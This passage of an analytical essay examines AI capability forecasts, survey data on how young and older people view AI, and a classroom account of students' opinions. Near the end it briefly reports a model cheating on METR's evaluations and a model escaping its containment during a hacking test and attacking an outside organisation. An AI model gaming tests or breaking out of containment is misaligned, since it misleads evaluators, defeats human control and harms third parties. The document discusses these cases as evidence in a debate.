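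The measured horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for doubt about how long people need for each task. If the estimates of those times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes could really be anything from about 1 hour 20 minutes to 7 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore more useful for resolving disagreements about the pace of progress than half-hour disagreements about the next result.

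Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take them 30. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doublings still sped up, though a forecaster who knew this in 2024 might reasonably have expected them to slow down. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and Faisal's figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days.

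Forecasters who work close to the research have had this problem too. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be under about 40 hours. About five weeks later METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In early March Cotra (2026) raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If the working week in November's update is a 50% horizon, it is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess. She may have been too cautious in January and then overcorrected.

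### Forecasts that ran ahead

Some forecasts of capability were too high, including predictions of an explosion in 2025, though people who expected 2026 to look like 2025 were also wrong. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress, included a curve on which the 80% horizon reached 4 hours at the end of 2025. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted in August 2025 that GPT-5 had managed only 25 minutes. The horizon was still 1.5 hours in April 2026, and even the May result was below 4 hours. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that the 50% horizon would reach 8 hours by August 2025, over three times what GPT-5 achieved.

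Forecasters make larger errors when they treat test results as forecasts of ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projected horizons with data published by OpenAI and Google on tasks inside their own companies. AI succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks that were about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. Horizons projected from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, and those in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times longer. Naam thinks the gap is growing.

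The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Naam discusses. The projected figures come from models' scores on a general index of benchmarks, not from METR's own tests of those models. Some of the tasks that staff set may also have been impossible, and if more than a fifth were, no model could have succeeded 80% of the time. But only a very large correction would close a thirtyfold gap, and Hong found the same kind of shortfall in tests on Epoch's own work.

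Well-known predictions about AI's place in working life have mostly been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September 2026 and marked only one as correct, the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's claim that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Hinton is one of the founders of modern AI, so a medical student could reasonably have given up radiology because of his prediction.

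The ledger is weak evidence about experts in general. Its anonymous compilers choose the predictions that attract the most attention, and these tend to be extreme. Amodei and Altman also run companies that benefit when people expect a lot from AI. Nobody in the ledger had to give a probability, so a prediction the speaker thought 30% likely counts the same as one the speaker was certain of.

The 2022 tournament offers a better comparison, though on a different technology. The forecasters who underestimated AI's test scores overestimated clean energy. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed 0.01 million. Superforecasters made smaller errors in the same direction. The forecasters were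 not simply pessimistic about technology, since they overestimated progress that depended on building plants and finding customers. Two clean-energy questions are too few to establish a rule, but AI's effects on employment also depend on what firms build and buy.

So far, forecasting panels have usually underestimated how well AI would do on tests, while prominent people have tended to predict that it would change work sooner than it did. The evidence for the panels' underestimates is much stronger, because it comes from scored probabilities. Expert panels have hardly been tested on social effects, since LEAP's forecasts for driverless rides, AI-assisted work hours and white-collar jobs run to 2030.

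When young people and experts disagree, the young people may therefore be more accurate. In 2022, a student who predicted higher test scores for AI than the median expert did was closer to the truth, but a survey that counted any difference from the experts as an error would have scored the student as wrong. On jobs, the experts' record is too short for agreement or disagreement with them to be strong evidence of how accurate young people's forecasts are.

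## What surveys show about age and expectations

Americans under 30 have heard more about AI than older Americans, use it more and now expect more harm from it. These differences don't show whether young people have a better idea of what AI will be able to do. Pollsters have seldom asked people of different ages when they expect developments in AI. When Swedish researchers did, older respondents gave slightly earlier dates for some developments.

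### Awareness, use and knowledge

*How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 5,119 American adults that Pew Research Center ran in February 2026. The table shows the share of each age group that gave each answer.

| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have heard a lot about AI chatbots | 66% | 52% | 35% | 20% |
| Ever use chatbots | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
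| Use chatbots daily | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
| Expect AI to have a negative effect on society over 20 years | 48% | 39% | 38% | 35% |
| Expect a positive effect | 14% | 17% | 18% | 15% |
| Not sure about the effect | 8% | 12% | 12% | 21% |

Awareness falls steadily with age, but chatbot use hardly falls before 50. In 2024, when Pew worded the question slightly differently, 55% of people under 30 and 41% of those aged 30 to 49 had used a chatbot. The older group closed most of that gap in two years, so familiarity with chatbots is not limited to the generation that first used them at school.

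Awareness among all adults has levelled off. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 26% had heard a lot about AI in 2022, 47% in 2025 and 48% in 2026.

Young people also know more of the vocabulary. When YouGov (2026) asked Americans in April what "LLM" stands for, 34% correctly chose "large language model", and Gen Z did best. But young adults did worse on questions about what AI can do. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults and scored them on 16 questions about AI's current abilities. People aged 55 and over made up 47% of the high scorers, and people aged 18 to 34 made up 36% of the low scorers, both more than their share of the sample. Yet people under 55 were more likely to describe their own knowledge as working or advanced.

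The score is an imperfect test because Bryson Gillette decided which answers were right, including on disputed matters such as whether AI can already act to prevent its own shutdown. Education may also explain part of the result, since 78% of the low scorers had no degree and many people in their early twenties have not had time to earn one. Still, the high scorers used AI about as often as adults in general, which is a reason not to treat frequent use as a sign of knowledge.

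### Who expects harm

In Pew's February survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 35% of people aged 65 and over. Part of that gap arises because a fifth of the oldest group said they were not sure. Excluding unsure respondents from both groups changes the figures to 52% and 44% and narrows the gap from 13 points to 8.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows a larger difference. The University of Pennsylvania centre asked 1,320 adults in June and July about AI's effect on the United States over the next ten years. Of those under 30, 47% expected a negative effect, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Only 213 respondents were under 30, so the margin of error for that group is about nine points, but a 17-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

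Greater use of AI does not explain why young adults are more negative. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected a negative effect, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. Young adults use AI more than people over 65. If we apply those three percentages to each age group's pattern of use, we would expect 38% of under-30s and 42% of over-65s to foresee a negative effect, but the under-30s were actually more negative. Comparing younger and older people who use AI equally often would therefore probably widen the gap.

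In a May 2026 poll by *The Economist* and YouGov, a third of adults under 30 said they were optimistic about AI's long-term effect on society, more than in any other age group and above the 19% of people aged 45 to 64. Among under-30s, 45% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would bring economic gains for everyone, compared with less than a third of people aged 45 and over. Under-30s were also less likely than people over 65 to say that AI is moving too fast (64% versus 79%). Pew, however, found almost no difference by age on that question, with 61% to 65% of every group saying AI is advancing too quickly.

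Wording may explain some of the conflict. Pew lets people answer that the good and bad effects will be equal, and about a quarter or more of each age group do. The samples also differ, because Pew recruits its panel at random while people can sign up for YouGov's. Even in YouGov's poll, pessimists clearly outnumbered optimists among young adults. Young adults could be more divided than older adults, with more optimists and more pessimists. The finding that young adults are more likely to expect harm has better support, since Pew, Annenberg and Gallup all report it.

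### The turn among young adults

Young Americans used to be the least worried about AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) compares six years of Pew surveys that asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned rose from 31% in 2021 to 42% in 2023 and 55% in June 2026. Among people aged 65 and over, it was 43% in 2021, 61% in 2023 and 59% in 2026. Concern in the older groups rose mostly between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new. It kept rising among the youngest adults, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%.

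The share of 18-to-29-year-olds who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, probably mostly because people who were already adults changed their minds, not because a more anxious generation reached adulthood. People who were under 18 in 2021 account for only five of the twelve ages in the 2026 group. If everyone else had stayed at 31%, about 89% of these newcomers would have to be more concerned than excited to bring the average up to 55%.

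Opinion about jobs changed in the same way. In 2024, 61% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 66% of people aged 30 to 49 and 69% of those aged 50 to 64. By June 2026 these three groups were nearly equal, at 73%, 74% and 72%, while the figure for people aged 65 and over was 63%. Only 39% of the AI experts Pew surveyed in 2024 expected fewer jobs. If the experts' view has not changed since, the gap between them and young adults has grown from 22 points to 34.

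In other polls, young adults were no more likely than middle-aged adults to expect job losses. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of 18-to-29-year-olds expecting fewer jobs within ten years rose from 62% to 75% in a year, while the share among 45-to-59-year-olds rose from 75% to 84%. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), based on a May poll, reports that most people of all ages expected job losses, but young people were somewhat less likely to. CBS suggests this may be because they are more familiar with AI. That explanation fits poorly with Pew's data, in which young adults became more likely to expect job losses as more of them used chatbots.

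Annenberg asked respondents whether AI's effect on employment would be good or bad. Among those under 30, 69% expected a negative effect, compared with 50% to 60% in the older groups. Younger and older adults may expect the same number of job losses, but younger adults may expect those losses to fall on people just starting work.

How worried young Americans say they are about AI and jobs depends heavily on the wording of the question. In Annenberg's survey of February and March 2026, 29% of adults under 30 were worried that AI could cost them their job or some of their hours, compared with 44% of people aged 30 to 49. In YouGov's May poll, 60% of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs that they and their families depend on. A student may not fear losing her weekend job in a café but still worry about a parent's accounting job or the career she is studying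 for.

All these questions measure the direction of the change people expect or how they feel about it, but not its size or timing. The rise from 61% to 73% shows that more young adults hold a broad view that most older people already held, but not that any of them expect the effects to be large or to come soon.

### Dates from Swedish adults

Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, surveyed Swedish adults of all ages about six developments that AI might bring about. Between June and October 2024, they invited a random sample of 4,046 people, and 1,026 took part. For each development, respondents first said whether AI would ever bring it about. Only those who said yes then chose when from six periods, ranging from "less than 1 year" to "more than 20 years".

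| Development | Expect it at some point | Expect it within 10 years | Correlation of age with date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 82.6% | 57% | −0.07 |
| Major increase in unemployment | 40.9% | 28% | −0.13 |
| Major improvement in living standards | 40.3% | 20% | −0.04 |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 38.7% | 28% | −0.07 |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% | 10% | −0.19 |
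| AI doing all types of job as well as people | 28.4% | 13% | −0.12 |

Most Swedes thought that AI would never do all jobs as well as people. That is a demanding standard, since AI researchers in the 2023 survey did not expect an even chance of automating all occupations until 2116. More Swedes expected superintelligent machines beyond human control than expected machines that could do every job. These answers are hard to reconcile, because a machine far more intelligent than people ought to be able to do most jobs. Some respondents may have considered each scenario separately, thinking of a film for one and their own workplace for the other.

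A negative correlation in the last column means that older people tended to give earlier dates. All six correlations are negative, but only those for unemployment and superintelligence are statistically significant. The stronger of the two, −0.19 for superintelligence, is still weak on a scale from −1 to 1. Age accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in how people ranked on that question (−0.19 squared is about 0.04). Of two respondents of different ages picked at random, the older would give the earlier date about 56% of the time, ignoring ties. Only about 320 people answered the superintelligence question, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.08 to −0.29.

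Asking about timing only among people who expect the event creates a more serious problem. Suppose that, out of 100 young people, 20 expect superintelligence within ten years, 20 expect it later and 60 say never. Out of 100 older people, 20 expect it within ten years, 5 expect it later and 75 say never. Among those who expect it, 80% of the older people and 50% of the young give an early date, so older people would appear to expect it sooner. Yet the same number in each group expect superintelligence within ten years, and the young are more likely to expect it at some point.

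There is some evidence that this happened. Fors Connolly and colleagues sorted respondents into three classes by their pattern of answers. About 65% of the class they call ambivalent expected uncontrollable superintelligence, compared with 11% of the optimists, and younger respondents were somewhat more likely than older ones to be ambivalent instead of optimistic. The overall effect of age on class fell just short of statistical significance, so the evidence is weak. Publishing the share of each age group that expected superintelligence within ten years, with people who said never included in the group's total, would answer the question.

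People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly tended to give later dates for superintelligence, and older respondents rated their knowledge lower. These differences in self-rated knowledge explain little of the age pattern. If the published correlations apply to the same people, controlling for self-rated knowledge would weaken the correlation between age and predicted date only from −0.19 to about −0.15.

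The Swedish data therefore do not support the idea that young people expect advanced AI sooner than older people do, but they are too weak to establish the opposite. They are also two years old, so the respondents had not seen any of the AI models released in 2025 and 2026.

### Knowing what the companies want to build

*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024), a report for the polling firm Public First, found that 44% of Americans didn't know that leading AI laboratories were trying to build superintelligence. People who don't know this have had little reason to ask when the laboratories might succeed. The published summary does not break down the 44% by age. The responses also show how loosely people use the relevant terms. When asked when an AI as smart as a human would first exist, 55% gave a date before the end of the 2030s, including the 28% of respondents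 who thought such an AI existed already.

Bryson Gillette's survey compares expectations by age, but it can't be used to compare awareness because the pollsters told respondents about the companies' plans before asking for their views. Among people aged 18 to 54, 72% thought that someone would develop AI that performs as well as skilled human experts, compared with 79% of people aged 55 and over. In the younger group, 28% thought that governments or technical limits would prevent superhuman AI, compared with 14% of the older group. These results are evidence against the idea that older people cannot imagine such machines. However, the younger group covers too wide an age range for the results to show much about Gen Z.

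The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49% of respondents expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. The institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, commissioned the survey. Before giving dates, respondents read that several named companies were working on such systems and that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or weeks, so some may have been repeating what they had just read. The institute's summary does not break down the dates by age.

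### Teenagers and students

Several large surveys cover only young people. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in September and October 2025. Of these teenagers, 31% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years and 26% expected a negative one. They were more hopeful about its effect on their own lives, with 36% expecting a positive effect and 15% a negative one.

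That survey of teenagers had no older group, but Pew asked adults a very similar question about four months later. Among 18-to-29-year-olds, only 14% expected a positive effect on society and 48% expected a negative one, 22 points more than among the teenagers. The comparison is rough because Pew reached the teenagers through their parents and the adults through a separate panel, and opinion was becoming more negative in the months between. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain by method alone.

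If the difference is real, it counts against explaining attitudes by generation alone. A 17-year-old and a 20-year-old were born only three years apart and encountered chatbots at almost the same time, but one is at school and the other may be looking for work. Stage of life explains a sharp change around the age of 18 better than year of birth does. Gallup's *How American Youth View and Use Artificial Intelligence* supports this explanation. In March 2025, Gen Z schoolchildren were more likely to feel excited than anxious about AI, while Gen Z adults were more likely to feel anxious.

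Pew also asked teenagers to compare today's AI with people at particular tasks, which comes closer to measuring knowledge than asking about the next 20 years. About half thought AI would do worse than a person at deciding whom to hire, and only 15% thought it would do better. More of them also said worse than better for driving, diagnosing illness and writing songs. Teaching a skill was the only task on which more of them favoured AI, with about a third saying better and a quarter saying worse. Around a quarter were unsure about diagnosis and hiring. Researchers can test what AI can do today, so tasks like these could show whether teenagers who judge present systems well also forecast well.

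In March 2025, Gallup surveyed 3,465 Gen Z Americans aged 13 to 28. For *The AI Paradox* (2026), it surveyed 1,572 aged 14 to 29 in February and March 2026. The share who said AI made them excited fell from 36% to 22%, and the share who felt hopeful fell from 27% to 18%. The share who felt angry rose from 22% to 31%, while the share who felt anxious barely changed, from 41% to 42%.

Gallup raised both age limits by a year, so the two surveys cover the same birth years. The drop in excitement therefore cannot come from gloomier teenagers entering the sample. Growing a year older is unlikely to explain a 14-point drop across the whole group, so the most likely cause is something that happened during the year. Excitement also fell by 18 points among daily users, who know the tools best. AI use hardly changed, with about half of Gen Z using it at least weekly in both years.

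People who use AI daily remained much more positive about it than others in 2026. 44% of daily users were excited and 18% were angry, while 4% of people who never use AI were excited and 59% were angry. This difference cannot show that using AI makes people like it, because people who dislike AI have good reason to avoid it.

Gallup found that 48% of school pupils in 2026 thought they would need to know how to use AI in their careers, not significantly different from 45% the year before. Among young workers, the share who thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed its benefits rose from 37% to 48%. Young people can come to resent a technology without changing their minds about how useful employers will find it, which is a good reason not to infer how soon they expect AI to advance from how they feel about it.

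The closest result to a capability forecast comes from an older and much smaller survey, which Harvard students ran among their fellow undergraduates in April 2024. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) covers 273 responses, excluding people who failed an attention check. About 40% agreed with a statement that AI would surpass people in nearly every respect within 30 years. About half of the 98 who had taken a computer science class on AI agreed, which implies that about a third of the others did.

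The class may have changed students' minds or attracted students who already expected a lot from AI. Computer science students were over-represented, and several of the survey's organisers belonged to a student group concerned with AI safety. Harvard undergraduates are also not very representative of people their age.

Hirabayashi and colleagues say that the students who had taken an AI class roughly agreed with AI researchers, who in 2023 gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at all tasks by 2047. This comparison treats the share of students who agreed with the statement as if it were a probability. A student who held the researchers' combined view would put the chance by 2054 above 50%, and so should have agreed. If all 98 had held that view, nearly all would have agreed, but half did. Individual researchers also disagree with one another, so the right comparison would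 be to put the same statement to them and count how many agree.

Around 85% of the students said they had been surprised by how good AI had become in the last few years. This suggests that they had underestimated AI's progress, as the forecasting panels had, although nobody had recorded the students' earlier forecasts and people are bad at remembering what they used to expect.

### The missing forecasts

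These surveys give detailed evidence about what young Americans have heard about AI, how often they use it and how they feel about it, but almost nothing in them could be checked against later events. Pew's questions about the next 20 years name no measurable outcome, Gallup's are mainly about feelings, and the Harvard statement covers 30 years and gives no probability. The evidence also comes only from the United States and Sweden, and a teenager in Lagos or Jakarta may have quite different reasons to hope for or fear AI.

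Pollsters have often left teenagers out. "Ages 13 to 18 are not always represented in full political polls," Hanebutt told TIME in 2024 about a survey of teenagers' views on AI. That is less true now. Britebound's *Teens and the AI Future* (2026) draws on a survey, conducted in October and November 2025, of 3,000 American secondary-school students, twice as many as Pew surveyed. Its four main questions cover how teenagers use AI, how schools shape that use, how ready students feel for work and how they expect AI to affect their future, but not when AI will reach a given level of ability.

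Some of the missing data on young adults may already have been collected. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports a survey by Zhang and Dafoe in which 2,000 American adults each gave the probability that such machines would exist by 2028, 2038 and 2068. The median for 2028 was 50% among people with a degree in computing or engineering and 54% among those without one. The paper also reports how support for building such machines varies with age, but it does not break down the forecasts by age. LEAP has more recent forecasts from the public, but it has not published them by age either.

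Finding out what teenagers expect would take a new survey. It would put a few of LEAP's questions to people aged 13 to 17, 18 to 29 and 50 or over in the same month, with the same background information. It could ask what share of work hours AI will assist in 2030, or in which year AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. Like LEAP's AGI question, it would ask for a probability before a date. About 400 people in each age group would usually be enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points, or perhaps 650 after allowing for weighting. Pew and Gallup have each surveyed more than 1,400 young people on AI in the past 15 months, so adding three or four such questions would cost them little. The first answers could be scored in 2030.

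## What happens when young people discuss the evidence

Pollsters usually question people who have had no reason to think about AI's future. In 2026 an instructor at a US public university, writing under a pseudonym, published an account of what students in global politics courses thought after studying the subject. The students had done readings and attended lectures on AI, its risks and its place in international rivalry. They had also nearly finished a project with Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that writes and runs software from instructions in plain English.

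Every student submitted written answers before class, and those who wanted to then joined a discussion. The instructor added views from a day-long workshop on AI held for a student organisation. Few students in the courses had done any programming, and few were in their final year.

### Slow progress and lost jobs

The students did not think AI had improved much since 2023. They had started using chatbots soon after ChatGPT came out, and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could already do most of what they wanted apart from making images and video. They saw chatbots as a useful, somewhat unreliable, mature product that companies would keep updating, as phone makers do with phones. Claude Code didn't change their minds. They found it useful, but many concluded that building software must always have been easy.

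The instructor thought the students were plainly wrong and tried to show them some history. After spending time with GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, the students conceded that AI had improved since then. They also heard that computers were beating the best human chess players a decade before they were born, and wondered why so little had followed. GPT-2 was a poor choice because the students doubted only the more recent progress, since 2023. A better test would have been to have them compare unlabelled answers from GPT-4 and a current model on one of their own assignments. The rapid growth of METR's time horizons shows that they were mistaken, at least about software.

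They were nevertheless very gloomy about work. At least a plurality agreed that AI would have taken the jobs they were hoping for by the time they graduated. Many raised their hands to say they expected to starve because of AI's effects on the economy. Some of this may have been dark humour in front of classmates, and the instructor considers Gen Z prone to exaggerated despair. Students at the workshop, by contrast, expected to be the next Mark Zuckerbergs because they were adapting, and expected their classmates to end up in a permanent underclass.

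Many students reconciled slow progress with mass job losses by assuming that employers want to get rid of workers even when it makes no commercial sense. They thought a chief executive would pay twice as much for AI that did a task half as well. That company would pay four times as much for the same amount of useful work, so a rival that kept its staff could undercut it, unless customers had nowhere else to go or could not judge the quality. The argument is much stronger if the AI is worse than a worker but also far cheaper. A system that does 70% of a junior employee's work for a tenth of the cost could displace people without any further technical progress, so the students were not contradicting themselves when they predicted both slow progress and mass job losses.

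Nearly all the summer students also thought AI was a financial bubble about to burst, and some took a recent increase in advertising for AI models as a sign of desperation. A minority hoped that employers would realise after a crash that AI could not replace people, while most thought that bad AI would take their jobs anyway. A crash would be weak evidence about the technology itself. American technology shares lost more than three-quarters of their value between 2000 and 2002, but internet use kept growing.

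### Why "slow" can go with an early date

When asked whether AI would be able to do a specific task by a specific year, students typically made fairly aggressive forecasts. The instructor found it odd that they then denied the predicted progress was fast or would have surprised a visitor from 2019.

People easily forget that a familiar result once seemed unlikely. Even in 2022, experts and superforecasters gave AI less than a one-in-ten chance of the Olympiad result it achieved in 2025. Most of the Harvard undergraduates who answered the 2024 survey said that AI's progress had surprised them.

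One explanation for the oddity is that schoolwork stopped being a good test of AI years ago. If a chatbot could write an acceptable essay in 2023, a student who wants nothing more will see little improvement in 2026. A recent graduate who replied to the instructor doubted this, because students bring harder problems to chatbots as they get older and should notice that the answers are still good. The instructor answered that the harder problems could hide the progress, because a 19-year-old who gets about as much help as she did at 16 may not realise that the chatbot is now doing harder work.

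Lack of experience with the work AI now automates probably matters too. Someone who has never spent a month writing a small program cannot tell whether Claude Code has saved her an hour or a month. One reader similarly said that people who have never used a paper map find it hard to judge the value of satellite navigation. Another objected that people who grew up with telephones can easily imagine life without them. People can imagine being unable to do what a technology allows, but it's harder to imagine how difficult an unfamiliar task used to be.

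Technical training does not guarantee a different view, though. An undergraduate who shared a long-term AI scenario with computer science students got replies dismissing it as speculation by people with something to sell. Another reader described a brother in Britain with a software engineering degree who had never heard of Claude Code. The brother predicted that AI would not come up in a job interview, but it took up the entire interview.

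The students also said that their professors constantly told them AI was unreliable. These warnings could explain why the students expected so little of AI, but not why they made aggressive forecasts for particular tasks. The students' own bad habits with chatbots may have reinforced the warnings. Many had never thought of giving a chatbot the syllabus, slides and readings before using it to study, and they blamed the model when the results were poor.

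Another reader suggested that the students may expect roughly the same progress as the instructor but have a different idea of what counts as a long time. This explanation fits the combination best. Three years is 15% of a 20-year-old's life and 6% of a 50-year-old's. Both could expect AI to do a junior accountant's work by 2030, but only the older one would call that fast. A pollster who asked whether AI was progressing quickly would then count the student as a sceptic, even if she expected the same progress by the same date as the experts. The instructor describes the students' forecasts only in general terms, so we can't tell how close they were to the experts'.

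### How far one classroom can be trusted

The contradiction may come partly from how the instructor combined the answers. The account describes a rough consensus, though the instructor acknowledges that students held a range of views. If 60% of a class thinks progress is slow and 60% expects AI to take their jobs, as few as 20% may believe both. The instructor also did not measure opinions before the readings, so it is unclear from the account whether studying AI changed anyone's mind. Students may have borrowed some ideas from the instructor, who would grade them. The instructor teaches the prisoner's dilemma, a model in which two sides each do better by cheating, and thinks this probably predisposed students to see the AI race that way. But most students thought the model would not fit a race that threatened to kill everyone, since a company that pressed ahead would die too. One strength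 of the account is that students wrote their answers before a confident speaker could sway the room.

Other people's experience supports some of this account. The recent graduate, whose friends were mostly computer science students worried about AI, had often heard classmates predict ruined careers and a bursting bubble, and dismiss talk of human extinction as a distraction. A second teacher, at a state university, also found that most students were negative about AI and that many expected a crash. That teacher had not noticed a belief in either slow or fast progress, and did not remember many students calling extinction a distraction. Some had found the arguments for catastrophic risk convincing. A third teacher, who had taught chemistry and physics about a year earlier, remembered that students quickly spotted worrying errors and that some were very reluctant to use chatbots for anything.

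These people all chose to reply on a forum where people often discuss the dangers of AI, and they describe only a handful of universities. Their replies still make it likely that pessimism about jobs and talk of an AI bubble are common among American students. The replies are weaker evidence that many students believe AI has hardly improved since 2023.

### Whose risks come first

Most of the students favoured an AI pause, but they wanted companies to slow deployment while continuing to train AI. They argued that would-be translators need time to choose another career, and that new lawyers need time to gain experience, because they thought experienced lawyers' jobs would be safe for decades. They also worried that someone would put an incompetent system in charge of a nuclear power station, and more training would make such systems more reliable.

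The problem they raised about lawyers is real. A firm that replaces its trainees with AI saves money at once, but the whole profession will run short of experienced lawyers later, and no single firm has much reason to prevent the shortage. But pausing deployment would help only if AI progressed slowly. Even if the length of task that models can complete doubled only once a year, models could do tasks 32 times as long by the end of a five-year pause. Experienced lawyers' jobs might then be no safer than the trainees' jobs had been. When the instructor pressed them, the students were content to stop research as well, if nothing else would prevent the job losses.

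Hardly any of the students gave the risk of AI escaping human control as a reason for a pause. They said AI has no desires and does nothing until someone gives it an instruction. They discussed a well-known thought experiment in which an AI system, told to make as many paperclips as possible, extracts the iron from people's blood. They argued that a system clever enough to do that would understand that nobody had asked it to. They expected it to stop when told to and to have no reason to resist being switched off.

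However, a model can understand what people intend and still not act on it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated in METR's tests, presumably had enough information to work out that the testers wanted real solutions. The instructor told the summer class about a similar case, the Hugging Face incident. During a hacking test at OpenAI, a model escaped the system meant to contain it and attacked an outside organisation where it expected to find the answers. The students were unimpressed because OpenAI had told the model to hack, and it had done so without causing much damage. But nobody had asked it to attack an outsider, and it did not need desires of its own to do so. The case is evidence against the students' view that a capable system will keep to what people meant, though it does not show that the model would have ignored an order to stop.

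Their argument about responsibility was stronger. They said that talk of "rogue" AI lets companies escape blame for defective products, as if Ford sold cars with faulty brakes and then complained about rogue cars. A company can be responsible for what its system does whether or not the system was following instructions. If anything, the possibility that AI may act in ways nobody intended is a reason to hold its makers to a higher standard.

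Some students went further and suspected companies of talking about extinction to keep people from discussing unemployment or the environmental damage from data centres. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such talk does distract people. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about AI catastrophe, others saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none.

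The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, participants who read the headlines rated those harms 0.42 points less serious on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no drop. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

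*US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2* also found that respondents who agreed with statements about one kind of risk tended to agree with statements about the other. The students' suspicion could still be right about institutions because, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes, an effect on individuals' concerns differs from an effect on funding, expertise or regulators' attention. Another version of the complaint is that warnings of extinction create hype, which attracts investment and so diverts attention from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler sequence, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment made people more afraid of extinction.

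Another reason the students gave for doubting the companies' sincerity was that nobody would build a machine they expected to kill everyone. That would be persuasive if the builders were certain, but an executive who puts the risk at 20% can be sincerely afraid and keep building. If she believes a rival will build the machine anyway, she would expect stopping to do little to reduce the danger, and she may think her own company would be more careful.

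When asked to assume that executives' fear was real, students in several discussions concluded that it was good news. They felt it was their only leverage, because executives who expect only other people to suffer have little reason to stop. One reader asked what would happen if the danger was real but the executives didn't believe in it. The students would then still face the danger, but without any leverage.

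### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that AI will change society slowly in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They call AI "normal" because they see it as comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. They argue that researchers may invent new methods quickly, but companies need longer to turn them into dependable products, and organisations need longer still to change their rules and habits. They also expect that people can keep AI under control.

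In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss one reason for the delay. An AI agent that books travel or drives a car has to fail in real use before its makers can correct the failures. Collecting that experience takes time, and many people do not want to be the test subjects.

This view supports the students' doubts about machines that suddenly escape control, and their demand for caution before anyone uses AI in a power station. It does not support their belief that AI has stopped improving, because adoption can be slow even when the models are improving fast. Narayanan and Kapoor expect quick technical advances but slow effects on society, so their view also conflicts with the students' expectation that the jobs they want will be gone by graduation.

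According to *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*, Narayanan would see it as strong evidence against the speed limit if AI generalised from games to open-ended tasks, or if developers could build truly convincing simulations. He would also find it very convincing if a small team built an agent reliable enough for shopping or planning a wedding, even one too slow and expensive to sell. Models that finish a week's software work are some evidence against his view, but the best models fail to meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, which is consistent with it. The second teacher had students read the essay along with the *AI 2027* scenario, and many thought the scenario sounded like unbelievable science fiction.

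### Before and after a public debate

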